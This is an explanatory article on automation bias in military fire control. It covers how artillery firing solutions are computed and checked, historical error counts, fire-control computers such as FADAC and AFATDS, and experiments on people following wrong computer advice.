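# Automation bias in military fire control: why operators accept computed firing solutions and why double checks miss errors

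## What a firing solution is and who checks it

Automation bias in military fire control is the tendency of the people who aim guns, rockets and missiles to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. Fire control means the people, sensors and computers that decide where and when to aim and fire a weapon. They produce a firing solution, which is the set of computed settings, such as direction, elevation and charge, meant to bring a projectile onto a target. A firing solution is a short row of numbers, and a correct row looks much like one that will land shells several kilometres from the target. Armies therefore expect people to check it before anyone fires, but sometimes people skip the check or miss the error. This is a serious problem in indirect fire, where the gun crew cannot see the target and has only the numbers to go by.

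### From observer to gun

The U.S. Army field manual FM 6-30 assigns indirect fire to a team of an observer, a fire direction centre and a firing unit, linked by communications. The observer finds a target and requests fire on it. The fire direction centre turns the request into a firing solution and sends it to the guns. The gun crews apply the settings to their weapons, load and fire, and the observer watches where the shells land and sends corrections.

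To work out a solution, the centre needs the positions of the gun and the target, the difference in height between them, the weather and the type of ammunition. Wind pushes a shell and dense air slows it. The shell's weight, the temperature of its propellant and the wear of the barrel all change how far it goes. The centre uses this information to work out the direction, the elevation of the barrel, the size of the propelling charge and, for a shell that must burst at a set moment, the fuze setting.

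An American unit of the 1990s that followed the *Battery or Platoon Fire Direction Center SOP*, a model procedure for working with paper charts, checked the mission at nearly every hand-over. The radio operator read the observer's request back to him. Two soldiers then plotted the target on separate firing charts, scaled pictures of the ground from which they measured distance and direction. One announced his measurement, and the other called "check" if his own agreed within a small tolerance or "hold" if it did not. On a "hold", the section chief examined the charts and decided which figure to use. Meanwhile the fire direction officer, who ran the centre, plotted the target on a situation map to check that it was safe to engage. He and the section chief then compared the finished solution with precomputed safety limits and announced "safe" or "unsafe". The elevation went to the guns only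 after "safe", which in effect kept them from firing until someone had approved the whole solution. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Manual Cannon Gunnery* is stricter about the safety limits themselves, which two certified people should compute "working independently".

The two chart operators will usually expose a slip in plotting, since they are unlikely to make the same one. But both plot from the same spoken request. If the observer has misread his map, both charts show the same wrong point, and the second operator properly calls "check". A mistake like this, which corrupts both the original result and the check so that the two agree, is called a shared error.

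Checks also take place at the gun. According to *Errors and Mistakes*, a page on the historical website British Artillery in World War 2, one man in a wartime British gun detachment set the sights, another prepared the charge, and the detachment commander checked both. The official reduced crew for the 25-pounder gun was four, but crews in the field often worked with three so that half the detachment could rest. The commander then loaded the gun himself, and nobody was officially responsible for checking his charge. The check lapsed because the fourth man was missing, without anyone deciding to abolish it.

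The observer makes a last check, but only after the first shells have landed and only if he can see them. In predicted fire, where the guns fire using only maps and calculations, nobody corrects the first rounds. A British committee investigated predicted fire in 1945 because of concern that perhaps as few as 7 per cent of engagements had been accurate enough. It traced much of the inaccuracy to old weather data and poor maps, so not every miss was somebody's fault. British gunners used "mistake" for a human slip and "error" for the natural variation in shells, weather and measurement.

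### Words for checking and for failing to check

A *double check* is any procedure in which a second person or device confirms a result before anyone uses it. For example, the gun commander looks at the sight after the layer has set it. An *independent check* is a double check in which the second person or device reaches the answer from different data or by a different method, without seeing the first answer. For example, an officer estimates the direction to the target from the map and the observer's description of the ground before looking at the computer's figure.

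In a fire direction centre, an officer might show *automation bias* by approving a solution because the computer produced it, without checking it against the map. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its actual error rate warrants. After a month of good solutions, the same officer might compare the range with the map only once a day, even though the computer makes enough errors to warrant checking every solution. Complacency is a habit, and a crew can be complacent for years without an accident.

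The two remaining terms describe errors a crew can make during a fire mission. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong computer output despite contradicting evidence, such as firing on the computed direction when the barrel plainly points away from the target area. An *omission error* is failing to act because the computer gave no warning, as when nobody notices that the solution is for the wrong type of shell because no light came on. A wrong shot does not by itself prove either error, since the crew may have received an observer's mistaken position and had nothing available to contradict it.

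### The errors of 1944

People made many mistakes in this chain before electronic computers entered it. The Armored Medical Research Laboratory at Fort Knox produced its *Study of Errors in Field Artillery Practice* (1944) when accelerated wartime training was sending less practised men to the guns. Theodore Hatch and Steven Horvath, the officers who prepared it, watched units at Fort Bragg and Fort Sill and collected the Field Artillery School's counts of its own troops' errors.

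The largest count, covering two years at the school's battery position, found 1,765 errors. Gun crews made 1,084 of them in deflection, the setting for direction, and 236 in range. Another 98 were in the distribution of fire among the guns. The battery executive, the officer responsible for pointing the guns in the same direction, made the other 347. The count doesn't include the total number of missions, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. A smaller count found 56 errors in 95 practice problems. Even a well-trained battalion at Fort Bragg made errors in 10 of its 16 problems.

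Communication was as risky as handling the guns. The school's communications department found an average of three communication errors per mission. Crews caught two-thirds of them before firing and missed about one per mission, and the fire direction centre added roughly one error of its own.

Fourteen of the 56 errors were of exactly 100 mils. A mil is 1/6,400 of a circle, so a 100-mil error in direction puts a shell about 100 metres to the side for every kilometre of range. Hatch and Horvath traced the "100 mil error" to instruments such as the panoramic sight, on which a gunner had to read the first two digits of an angle from one scale and the last two from another. In a test on deliberately awkward angles, 17 experienced men made this error 16 times in 340 readings. Inexperienced men made about four times as many errors overall, in much the same pattern.

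In one incident, the check itself caused the error. A gun crew received orders to shift left 110 and then right 10. A gunner asked for confirmation and heard "Command was L 100", the correct sum of the two. He took it for a new order replacing the second, added it to the first, and ended up 110 mils out.

Hatch and Horvath concluded that errors arose wherever someone formulated, passed on or carried out a command, recorded data, computed, or set and read an instrument. Training made errors rarer but hardly changed where they occurred. This was a first, partial report based on limited observation, and they granted that it merely corroborated what artillery officers already knew. It is good evidence that errors occurred at every step, but much weaker evidence of how often wartime batteries made them.

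### FADAC

An electronic computer could do the arithmetic and chart reading on this list, but not the talking or the setting of sights. The U.S. Army's first widely used computer for cannon was the M18 gun direction computer, known as FADAC. It weighed 210 pounds, had its own generator and displayed numbers on a row of glowing tubes. The U.S. Army's *Operation of the Gun Direction Computer M18, Cannon Gunnery Application* (1970) justifies the computer by its accuracy and flexibility. Soldiers working by hand used assumed or approximate values because they had no time to use better ones. FADAC used the actual values to simulate the shell's flight. It tried an elevation, calculated the shell's path through the weather in small steps, measured the miss and tried again until the miss was small.

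According to the U.S. Army's *Operation of Gun Direction Computer M18, Cannon Application* (1964), FADAC used standard values if the operator didn't enter the weather or the propellant temperature, and defaulted to high explosive if he didn't specify a shell. It kept his entries in memory until he changed them, even after he switched the power off. By 1970, the first item on the Army's list of common mistakes was failing to record the end of a mission in the computer, so that the old charge, shell and fuze carried over to the next target.

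FADAC halted the program and flickered a light when a coordinate did not have five digits, but it accepted a five-digit coordinate for the wrong place. The operator could also test the memory and, in quiet periods, run a sample problem with a known answer. The sample problem would show whether the machine was computing properly, but it could not reveal errors in the data for the next mission.

The Army warned in 1970 that with erroneous data FADAC "will produce poor results". It made supervisors responsible for the correctness of what operators entered, and pointed out that they could recall every entry to the display. It also required each centre to keep a manual system alongside the computer. Manual and computed results would "not necessarily agree", since the manual ones were approximate, so anyone who compared them had to judge whether a difference came from approximation or from a mistake.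 A person already inclined to trust the machine could easily attribute the difference to approximation. Under the 1990s procedure, units were to use one computer first, a second as backup, and the charts only in an emergency.

### AFATDS and the question of when to stop for a person

The Army began fielding the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS) in 1997 to replace two earlier systems, TACFIRE and IFSAS. At first it handled tactical fire direction, which goes beyond ballistics to cover which target to attack first, with which unit and what ammunition. Version 6, due for release in April 2002, was to add the computing of gun settings, which a separate battery computer had done until then. Field Artillery (2002), the branch's professional bulletin, carried two articles that year on how officers should work with AFATDS.

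AFATDS ranks incoming missions by value, tests them against boundaries and other restrictions, and recommends an attack. The officer can accept, reject or modify the recommendation at "intervention points", which commanders set in advance. Other missions pass through automatically. Colonel James Boatner, who managed the Army's requirements for the system, wanted few intervention points. He argued that "management by exception should be the goal" because fire would come too late if every post along the chain stopped every mission. He hoped predictable results would build commanders' confidence and encourage them to process missions "with less human intervention".

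The reason for this was time pressure. The 4th Infantry Division, the Army's first digitised division, worked to a standard of 59 seconds or less from finding a target to firing on it. Its former commander, Lieutenant General Benjamin Griffin, told Field Artillery that the Army also had to assess carefully when humans must intervene, to avoid hitting its own troops. Boatner's own article contains some evidence that human review need not delay fire much. In a simulated battle among civilians, the division's artillery commander doubled the recommended safety distance for cannon missions, and the system sent humans many more requests for clearance. The brigade commanders still felt that they had responsive fire. That is an impression from one exercise, but it gives some reason to doubt the advice to intervene as little as possible.

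Where an intervention point was set, the software made the officer open the attack options and the computed settings before he could accept them. This guaranteed that the figures appeared on his screen, but did not require him to compare them with anything.

The Army is now replacing AFATDS with the Artillery Execution Suite, or AXS. The 4th Infantry Division switched in September 2025, according to the U.S. Army's *From Vietnam to the future*, while Military & Aerospace Electronics' *RTX Raytheon to update AFATDS fire-support command and control* (2025) reported a new $15.4 million contract to upgrade the old system that December. The U.S. Army's *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* describes AFATDS as long reliable, but soldiers had grown used to working around its problems, according to Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025), and the division's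 commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, described troubleshooting as a normal part of operating it. Crews who expect problems with a program have a reason to keep checking what it does. They could lose that reason if AXS runs more smoothly, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### Three faults that look alike from the impact area

A shell can land in the wrong place because the computer miscalculated, because it calculated correctly from wrong data, or because the crew made a mistake in carrying out a correct solution. These errors need different checks, which is easy to miss when all three are called "computer error".

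A computation error produces wrong settings from correct data. A soldier who misreads a table can cause one, and so can a program. FADAC had a shortcut for observers' corrections that adjusted the previous solution by trigonometry instead of simulating the flight again. It did the full calculation for a single large correction, but the U.S. Army cautioned in 1970 that it did not check whether several small corrections added up to a large one. The Army's Armaments Center now classes its fire control programs as safety-critical software, according to the U.S. Army's *Armaments Center's zero-defect culture embraces Agile and other modern software development approaches*. Solving a problem with a known answer, or repeating the calculation by another method, can expose this kind of fault.

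If the data entered is wrong, the computer can calculate correctly and still produce the wrong settings. The target's position may have the wrong hemisphere or sign, the weather data may be hours old, or the charge entry may be left over from the last mission. Repeating the calculation with the same entries produces the same settings, so to find the error someone has to check the entries against their sources, which are the observer, the map and the ammunition on the ground.

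When a gun crew makes a mistake in carrying out a correct firing solution, the fire direction centre has no record of the mistake. Hatch and Horvath found that the most common error in executing commands was shifting the gun left when the order was to shift right, or the reverse. They also saw gunners use the wrong aiming stakes, and one who set the elevation correctly but never levelled the gun. Only someone who looks at the gun can catch these errors. Computation errors can now occur at the gun too, because the Paladin self-propelled howitzer can compute its own settings from target information that AFATDS sends.

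Automation bias matters when the computation or the data is wrong, because the crew has a computer's answer and might have evidence against it. It does not apply when a gunner turns his sight the wrong way, because doubting the computer would not help him.

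## How operators come to accept a computed answer

A fire direction officer can become complacent without deciding to stop checking solutions against the map. Psychologists have studied this change mainly in flight simulators and university laboratories, where they can make a computer give a wrong answer and record how people respond.

### How checking lapses

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) traced complacency and automation bias, which researchers used to treat as separate problems, to how people divide their attention. In its model, people who use a system that works well and consistently become more inclined to leave it unwatched, some more readily than others. Whether they do depends on their other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency where manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. An officer with radio messages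 to answer and ammunition to count, for example, will give those jobs the attention he used to give the map, because neglecting them causes problems at once, while failing to check the solution almost never does.

When an operator doesn't check a computed solution, usually nothing bad happens because the solution was correct. The mission goes as it would have if he had checked, only faster, and this strengthens his habit of not checking. If he notices a failure, the habit weakens and he checks more for a while.

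Eventually an operator may look at the evidence without taking it in. He opens the map because the procedure requires it and puts his finger on the target, and anyone watching would think he had checked. But he has already accepted the solution, and he does not notice that the target is on the wrong side of the river.

Operators may come to monitor automation less through ordinary learning from a run of good results, without any laziness. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of an operator, built from simple units that learn by adjusting their connections. The simulation reproduced both the decline in people's monitoring under automation and the benefit of handing control back to them from time to time.

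Relying on a good computer can also be a sensible decision. An officer might study the system's test record and decide to compare every solution roughly with the map but recompute only one in twenty. He could say which errors this would miss and why he accepted the risk, and he would check more after a software update or a move to unfamiliar ground. An officer who drifted into the same routine has no reasons for it, so he has nothing to reconsider when circumstances change.

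### One wrong solution in fifty days

Suppose that one solution in 1,000 is wrong and a crew handles 20 a day. The crew would meet one error every 50 days on average. But if errors are independent of one another, about 37 per cent of crews (0.999^1,000) would meet none in 50 days, and about one in seven would meet none in 100. A crew with such a record knows less about its computer than it probably thinks, because even a computer that was wrong three times as often would give one crew in twenty a faultless 50 days.

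If one solution in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes half a minute, the crew spends 500 minutes, a little over eight hours, checking for every error there is to find. The other 999 checks only confirm that the solution was right, as the crew expected. Suppose the crew cuts back to checking one solution in ten, chosen at random. At 20 solutions a day, it will now find an error once in 500 days on average, and by then many of the crew will probably have moved on. Nine errors in ten go to the guns, and the crew hears of them only if somebody sees the shells land in the wrong place and traces the fault back to the solution. If nobody does, the computer appears ten times as reliable as it is, and the crew takes this as a reason to check even less.

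For the same reason, a better computer can leave people worse at catching its mistakes. A crew whose computer is wrong once in 100 solutions might meet an error every five days, stay alert and catch 90 per cent of the errors, so that 10 wrong solutions in 10,000 get through. If the army then supplies a computer that is wrong once in 1,000, the crew might fall out of practice and catch only 20 per cent, so that eight in 10,000 get through. The new computer makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only a fifth. The catch rates are invented, but they show how planners could overestimate the benefit of a better computer. If they assumed that the crew would stay as alert as before, they would expect only one wrong solution in 10,000 to get through.

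The crew in this example is still no worse off overall than it was with the poor computer, and it has saved a good deal of work. But it has become a weak safeguard, which matters if the rest of the procedure relies on its checks. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly warns that if medical AI rarely errs, clinicians may grow less vigilant and miss the few errors it makes.

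### Pilots and the false engine fire

Aviation researchers were the first to measure how readily trained people follow a wrong prompt. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist made the same mistake, so the emergency alone misled some pilots, and the automated advice tripled the proportion.

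Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested pilots used to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

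Pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" signs of trouble that the simulator had never displayed. A fire direction officer could likewise sincerely recall checking a solution against the map when he had not, so an inquiry into a misdirected shot should trust a log of what he opened on his screen over his own account.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful people may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than the inexperienced ones.

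### The same task with and without an aid

The pilot studies did not show whether people would have missed the same things without a computer. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this directly in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the experiment.

In one experiment, eighty students each worked at a screen divided into four. In one quarter, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In two others, they watched gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half the students, the last quarter showed prompts from an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but the gauges and map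 were always right.

The session contained 100 events. The aid gave no prompt on six of them and a wrong prompt on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without the aid. Students followed the wrong prompts an average of 3.92 times out of six (65 per cent), even though instruments they knew to be perfect showed otherwise, and only one student never followed a wrong prompt.

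The aid was right on the other 88 events, and the students who used it responded correctly to 83 of them, compared with 72 for the students without it. The aided students also did better over the whole session, with 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7. The abstract of the published paper reports that the unaided students performed better, but by these figures they did so only on the events where the aid failed.

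The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who thought it made more mistakes tended to follow fewer wrong prompts. But the strongest link in Skitka's data was between error and responsibility. The more students felt that the aid had taken over the job of watching the gauges and map, the more often they followed it into error.

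The tracking results fit the attention model less well. If the students watched the gauges less because they had moved their attention to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but Skitka found no significant difference. The students also found the session no easier than the unaided group did.

The experiment also differs from a fire direction centre in how often the aid failed. The trials lasted a little over an hour in total, and the aid failed about every six minutes. The students missed its failures even though they had already encountered several, which makes the result more striking. But the experiment did not measure how 50 days without a failure would affect a trained crew.

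### Not looking, and looking without taking it in

A student who followed a wrong prompt may not have looked at the gauge, or may have seen it and believed the aid instead. Skitka separated these explanations with written scenarios that showed readers both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft with two engines. The computer reported a fire in one engine, the gauges showed that the other was failing, and the students had to choose which to shut down. They made 18 such choices, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges.

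The bias disappeared, with an average score of 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). When one source was more reliable, most students chose it, whether it was the gauges or the computer. Skitka concluded that people in her simulator had acted before they looked, rather than looking and dismissing what they saw. If that is right, designers could help considerably by displaying contrary evidence next to the computed answer. But the scenarios were an easy test because the students had no time pressure and were given exact reliability figures, which no real officer has.

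Students' choices were less balanced when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing. In a scenario about a nuclear reactor, they leaned towards whichever source recommended a shutdown, especially if leaving the reactor running could endanger the public. A firing solution also calls for action, and it usually arrives while someone is waiting for fire support.

Later experiments with real material suggest that having the evidence to hand helps less. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports a study in which 120 senior medical students prescribed drugs for imaginary patients. Each list of drugs contained one that would be dangerous for the patient. The students could open a drug reference at any time, and the experimenters told them to trust it over the computer's alerts. Sometimes the alerts were correct, sometimes there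 were none, and sometimes the software missed the dangerous drug and flagged a harmless one.

A log recorded what the students opened and for how long. Students who used the reference spent 34 per cent of their time reading it without alerts, 27 per cent with faulty alerts and 18 per cent with correct ones. Those who never opened the relevant page made more errors. These findings support Skitka, but 46 per cent of students with faulty alerts missed the dangerous drug even though they had opened the page that identified it. A similar share opened the page for the harmless drug and still followed the false alert.

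Part of this has nothing to do with computers, because 35 per cent of students also opened the right page and missed the danger when they had no alerts. Reading a drug reference is hard, and some students probably didn't understand what they read. The faulty alerts could account for only the difference between 35 and 46 per cent, which is 11 percentage points.

Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias "weak" when people fail to consult available evidence, and "strong" when they know of contrary evidence and follow the computer anyway. They liken the weak form to negligence and regard the strong form as misplaced deference. The medical students who opened the right page are hard to classify, because a log of opened pages does not record whether a student noticed the warning and overruled it or read past it. In a fire direction centre, an officer who does not look at the map needs a reason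 or a reminder to look, while one who looks without noticing the error might do better with an independent check, made before he sees the computer's figure.

Experience does not always protect doctors from this problem either. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong computer advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, even with the image in front of them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, similarly led physicians to wrong diagnoses.

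### What a check costs

Automation bias can occur even when people have only one task, so divided attention does not fully explain it. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the evidence for the common view that divided attention is the cause. Lyell and Coiera screened 890 papers and kept 40 in which people could have checked the computer and done the task themselves. The single tasks in which the bias appeared were typically diagnostic, and verifying the computer's answer took a lot of information and thought. Lyell and Coiera suggested reducing the mental load, but warned that few of the studies had tested statistically whether people did worse with the computer than without it.

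An officer checking a firing solution can see from a map within seconds whether the direction is roughly right. But he would have to repeat much of the calculation to verify the correction for wind and air density, and under pressure he will probably accept the computer's figure. His check is therefore likely to catch a target in the wrong valley but miss an error of 200 metres.

But less work may not lead to more checking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the first report on the experiment with the medical students, found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases affected automation bias. A further analysis found that the students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them, probably because they were not checking.

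Telling people to check has also had disappointing results. In a follow-up to the gauge experiment, Skitka told some participants that they must verify every prompt, and half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside each prompt. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, and neither did adding a second crew member. Participants who were taught beforehand what omission and commission errors are and how they arise followed an average of 2.6 wrong prompts out of six, against 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

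### When reliance counts as a bias

A crew that has fired on a wrong solution can object that "bias" is a judgement made in hindsight. The crew may have accepted 1,000 solutions, 999 of them right, but the inquiry examines only the wrong one. Average results partly support this objection. The students in Skitka's experiment did better with an aid that failed on 12 events in 100, and *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials that found benefits from computerised decision support in medicine.

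However, an average counts all mistakes equally. Skitka's figures imply that the aid led to about eleven more correct responses where it worked and about six fewer where it failed. If each of those six mistakes had done twice as much harm as an ordinary one, the students would have been better off without the aid. A wrong firing solution can do far more than twice as much harm as a slow one, which is a reason to check the computer but not necessarily to switch it off.

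Researchers can judge a crew's checking separately from whether it happened to catch an error. On every mission, not only the one that went wrong, they can record how much evidence the crew samples before deciding, then compare that with how much checking the error rate and possible harm warrant. A crew that had good reason to recompute one solution in twenty and did so was not complacent, even if the error was among the other nineteen.

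*Check the box!* reports an experiment using such measures, in which people chose between job applicants with an AI's help while the researchers recorded their time, clicks and pages visited. Participants who had been warned that the system made errors clicked an average of 22 times in one of the detailed views, against 12 for a control group. Those who had been made responsible for the decision averaged 14 or 15 clicks. Imposed accountability also did little for the pilots. People within each group varied widely, so these averages are only a rough guide.

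Sampling is a fair test only if the operator had contrary evidence to sample and time to check it. Jovchevski and colleagues would excuse someone with an unreasonable workload. An officer who has five seconds to approve a solution may be doing as well as a bad procedure allows. The measure also misses the strong form of the bias, since a person who looks at everything and then defers to the computer would score well.

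People can also trust a computer too little. Jovchevski and colleagues describe "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen a computer err start to reject its advice even where it outperforms them. Alberdi et al. (2009) also treat both too little and too much trust as dangers. A crew that saw the computer make its only error in the first week might spend the next month using rough map estimates to overrule correct solutions.

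The experimenters could easily tell who was wrong in the laboratory because they had guaranteed that the gauges were right. A fire direction centre has no such guarantee about its map or its observer. When the map conflicts with the computed solution, the officer has to find out which is wrong. Until he does, neither firing on the computed solution nor rejecting it is obviously the unbiased choice.

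## Experiments on military decisions made with computer advice

In most experiments on automation bias in military tasks, researchers ask people to identify a target or choose a weapon and give them computer advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Many of the participants have been students. The experiment closest to the work of a fire direction centre was a simulation in which people decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy.

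### A list or a recommendation

*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation that Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman ran. Participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly one to engage it, with one of four kinds of computer aid. The simplest aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units, and participants judged the pairings themselves. The other three aids made recommendations. One ranked all the pairings, one showed the top three and one showed only the top choice. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

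When the aid was right, participants chose faster and more accurately. Accuracy improved most with the aid that showed a single best pairing. When the aid was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of recommendation, but not with the plain list. The drop was larger with the more reliable aid, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute the difference to how much each aid leaves the user to work out. Someone with a plain list still has to work out why one pairing is better than another, with the facts in front of him. When the computer ranks the pairings, he no longer has to do this, and he may stop looking for options the computer did not offer.

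They advise designers of high-risk systems to keep the automation of decisions at a "moderate level", so that the operator still takes part in them. The experiment only partly supports this. Participants who saw the full ranking could still choose any option, yet their accuracy fell sharply when the ranking was wrong. Being free to choose the second option may not protect an officer much if the computer has ranked the wrong one first.

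An older experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) had a similar result. Participants identified and engaged targets in an air defence task. Imperfect advice harmed their performance more when the aid recommended an identification than when it only reported the target's status.

An army could apply this to the choice of target and firing unit, where AFATDS now recommends an attack. Applying it to the gun settings would be harder, because an officer can compare two units' distances from a target by eye but needs the computer to work out an elevation.

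### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

The Tactical Tomahawk is a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. If a new target appears, someone has to choose which missile to divert to it. While developing the missile, the U.S. Navy had to decide whether a decision aid should list the options or recommend one. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a possible aid on 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia, using paper printouts instead of a working system.

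The students trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz, which six others failed. Each then did two trials. A printed table showed which missiles could reach the new target and how long remained to redirect each one. The student circled the best missile while a classmate timed the decision with a stopwatch. In one of the trials, the table also showed the computer's rating of each missile as a circle shaded from white to black. For half the students, the briefing for this trial included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top-rated missile the wrong choice.

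The ratings made students significantly faster but not significantly more accurate. Students with a wrong recommendation gave more wrong answers than those with a correct one (p = 0.024). They took no longer to decide, so the conflict between the rating and the briefing apparently did not slow them down.

Some of these errors may have had little to do with the computer. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, which made their problem harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. They still dropped the ratings from the next prototype, in which the computer would search for missiles that could reach the target and the operator would choose among them. This seems reasonable despite the weak evidence, because the ratings had saved time without improving the choice. Automating the search would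 still save much work, since the Navy expected to launch as many as 128 missiles in one strike.

Cummings and Guerlain also cite a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than unaided pilots when its advice was right and worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid tell pilots what to do only if its advice was perfectly reliable, and otherwise just show them the state of the aircraft.

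### Time pressure

Operators might rely more on a computer when they are short of time. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analysed how 16 people, mostly MIT students, matched Tomahawk missiles to missions with a five-minute time limit. Participants could do this by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always obeyed the firm rules, such as which warhead a mission required, but was usually not the best one available.

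In one of the two sessions, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities of the missions. Participants then had 90 seconds to plan again. The odds that they used the computer were twice as high in this session as in the other (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and their overall scores did not differ significantly.

The computer's plan was always valid, so asking for it under time pressure was a sensible way to save time and does not show that pressure causes automation bias. The participant with the best score under pressure took the computer's plan and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. To find out whether hurried people overlook errors, the researchers would have had to put errors in the plan. Pressure can evidently also make people forget to use the computer. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used it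 when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly.

### Rejecting good advice

A few people in the same experiment refused to use the computer's plan. They did not know the algorithm, had heard that its plans were not optimal, and believed they could do better by hand. From what the researchers observed, these people coped worst when the orders changed. Another participant, an experienced U.S. Air Force officer who was used to planning flights with a computer, considered the automatic plan "good enough" and worked from it.

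People can show algorithm aversion without having seen a computer make a mistake, as those who refused the missile plan did. Researchers also use the term for any preference for one's own judgement over a more reliable algorithm.

In three experiments for *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (2002), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues studied how nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used human and automated aids when looking for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The students said they thought more highly of the automated aids, but they were more likely to disregard them than the human ones, and they relied on themselves more than they should have. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect a machine to be almost perfect, so its mistakes stand out more than a colleague's would.

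Trained soldiers reject good aids too. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) describe U.S. Army operators who land the Shadow drone by hand although it has a highly reliable automatic landing system. Landing by hand involves a long checklist and more chances to make a mistake. Wilson and colleagues don't say how common manual landings are.

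Over-reliance is most likely when a computer is usually right, its errors are hard to see and the operator has no independent answer to compare with its output. Aversion is more likely when the operator has seen an obvious error or is confident of doing the job unaided. Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose trust when an aid gets wrong a target that they find easy to identify. If this applies to gunnery, an officer might distrust a computer for weeks after it placed a target in the middle of a lake, an error anyone could have caught. A 200-metre error could do far more harm without reducing the officer's trust, because it would go unnoticed.

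### West Point cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the largest of these experiments, a 2022 online survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most.

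In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with feedback, then classified ten partly obscured aircraft with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing tests.

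In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong in these rounds, civilians switched to it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. Their lower figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. Even the higher figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because they include people whose first answer was already wrong.

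The cadets were also better at the task. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the civilians had identified 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer his own answer to the computer's, so it is doubtful that switching shows bias. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found that the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill.

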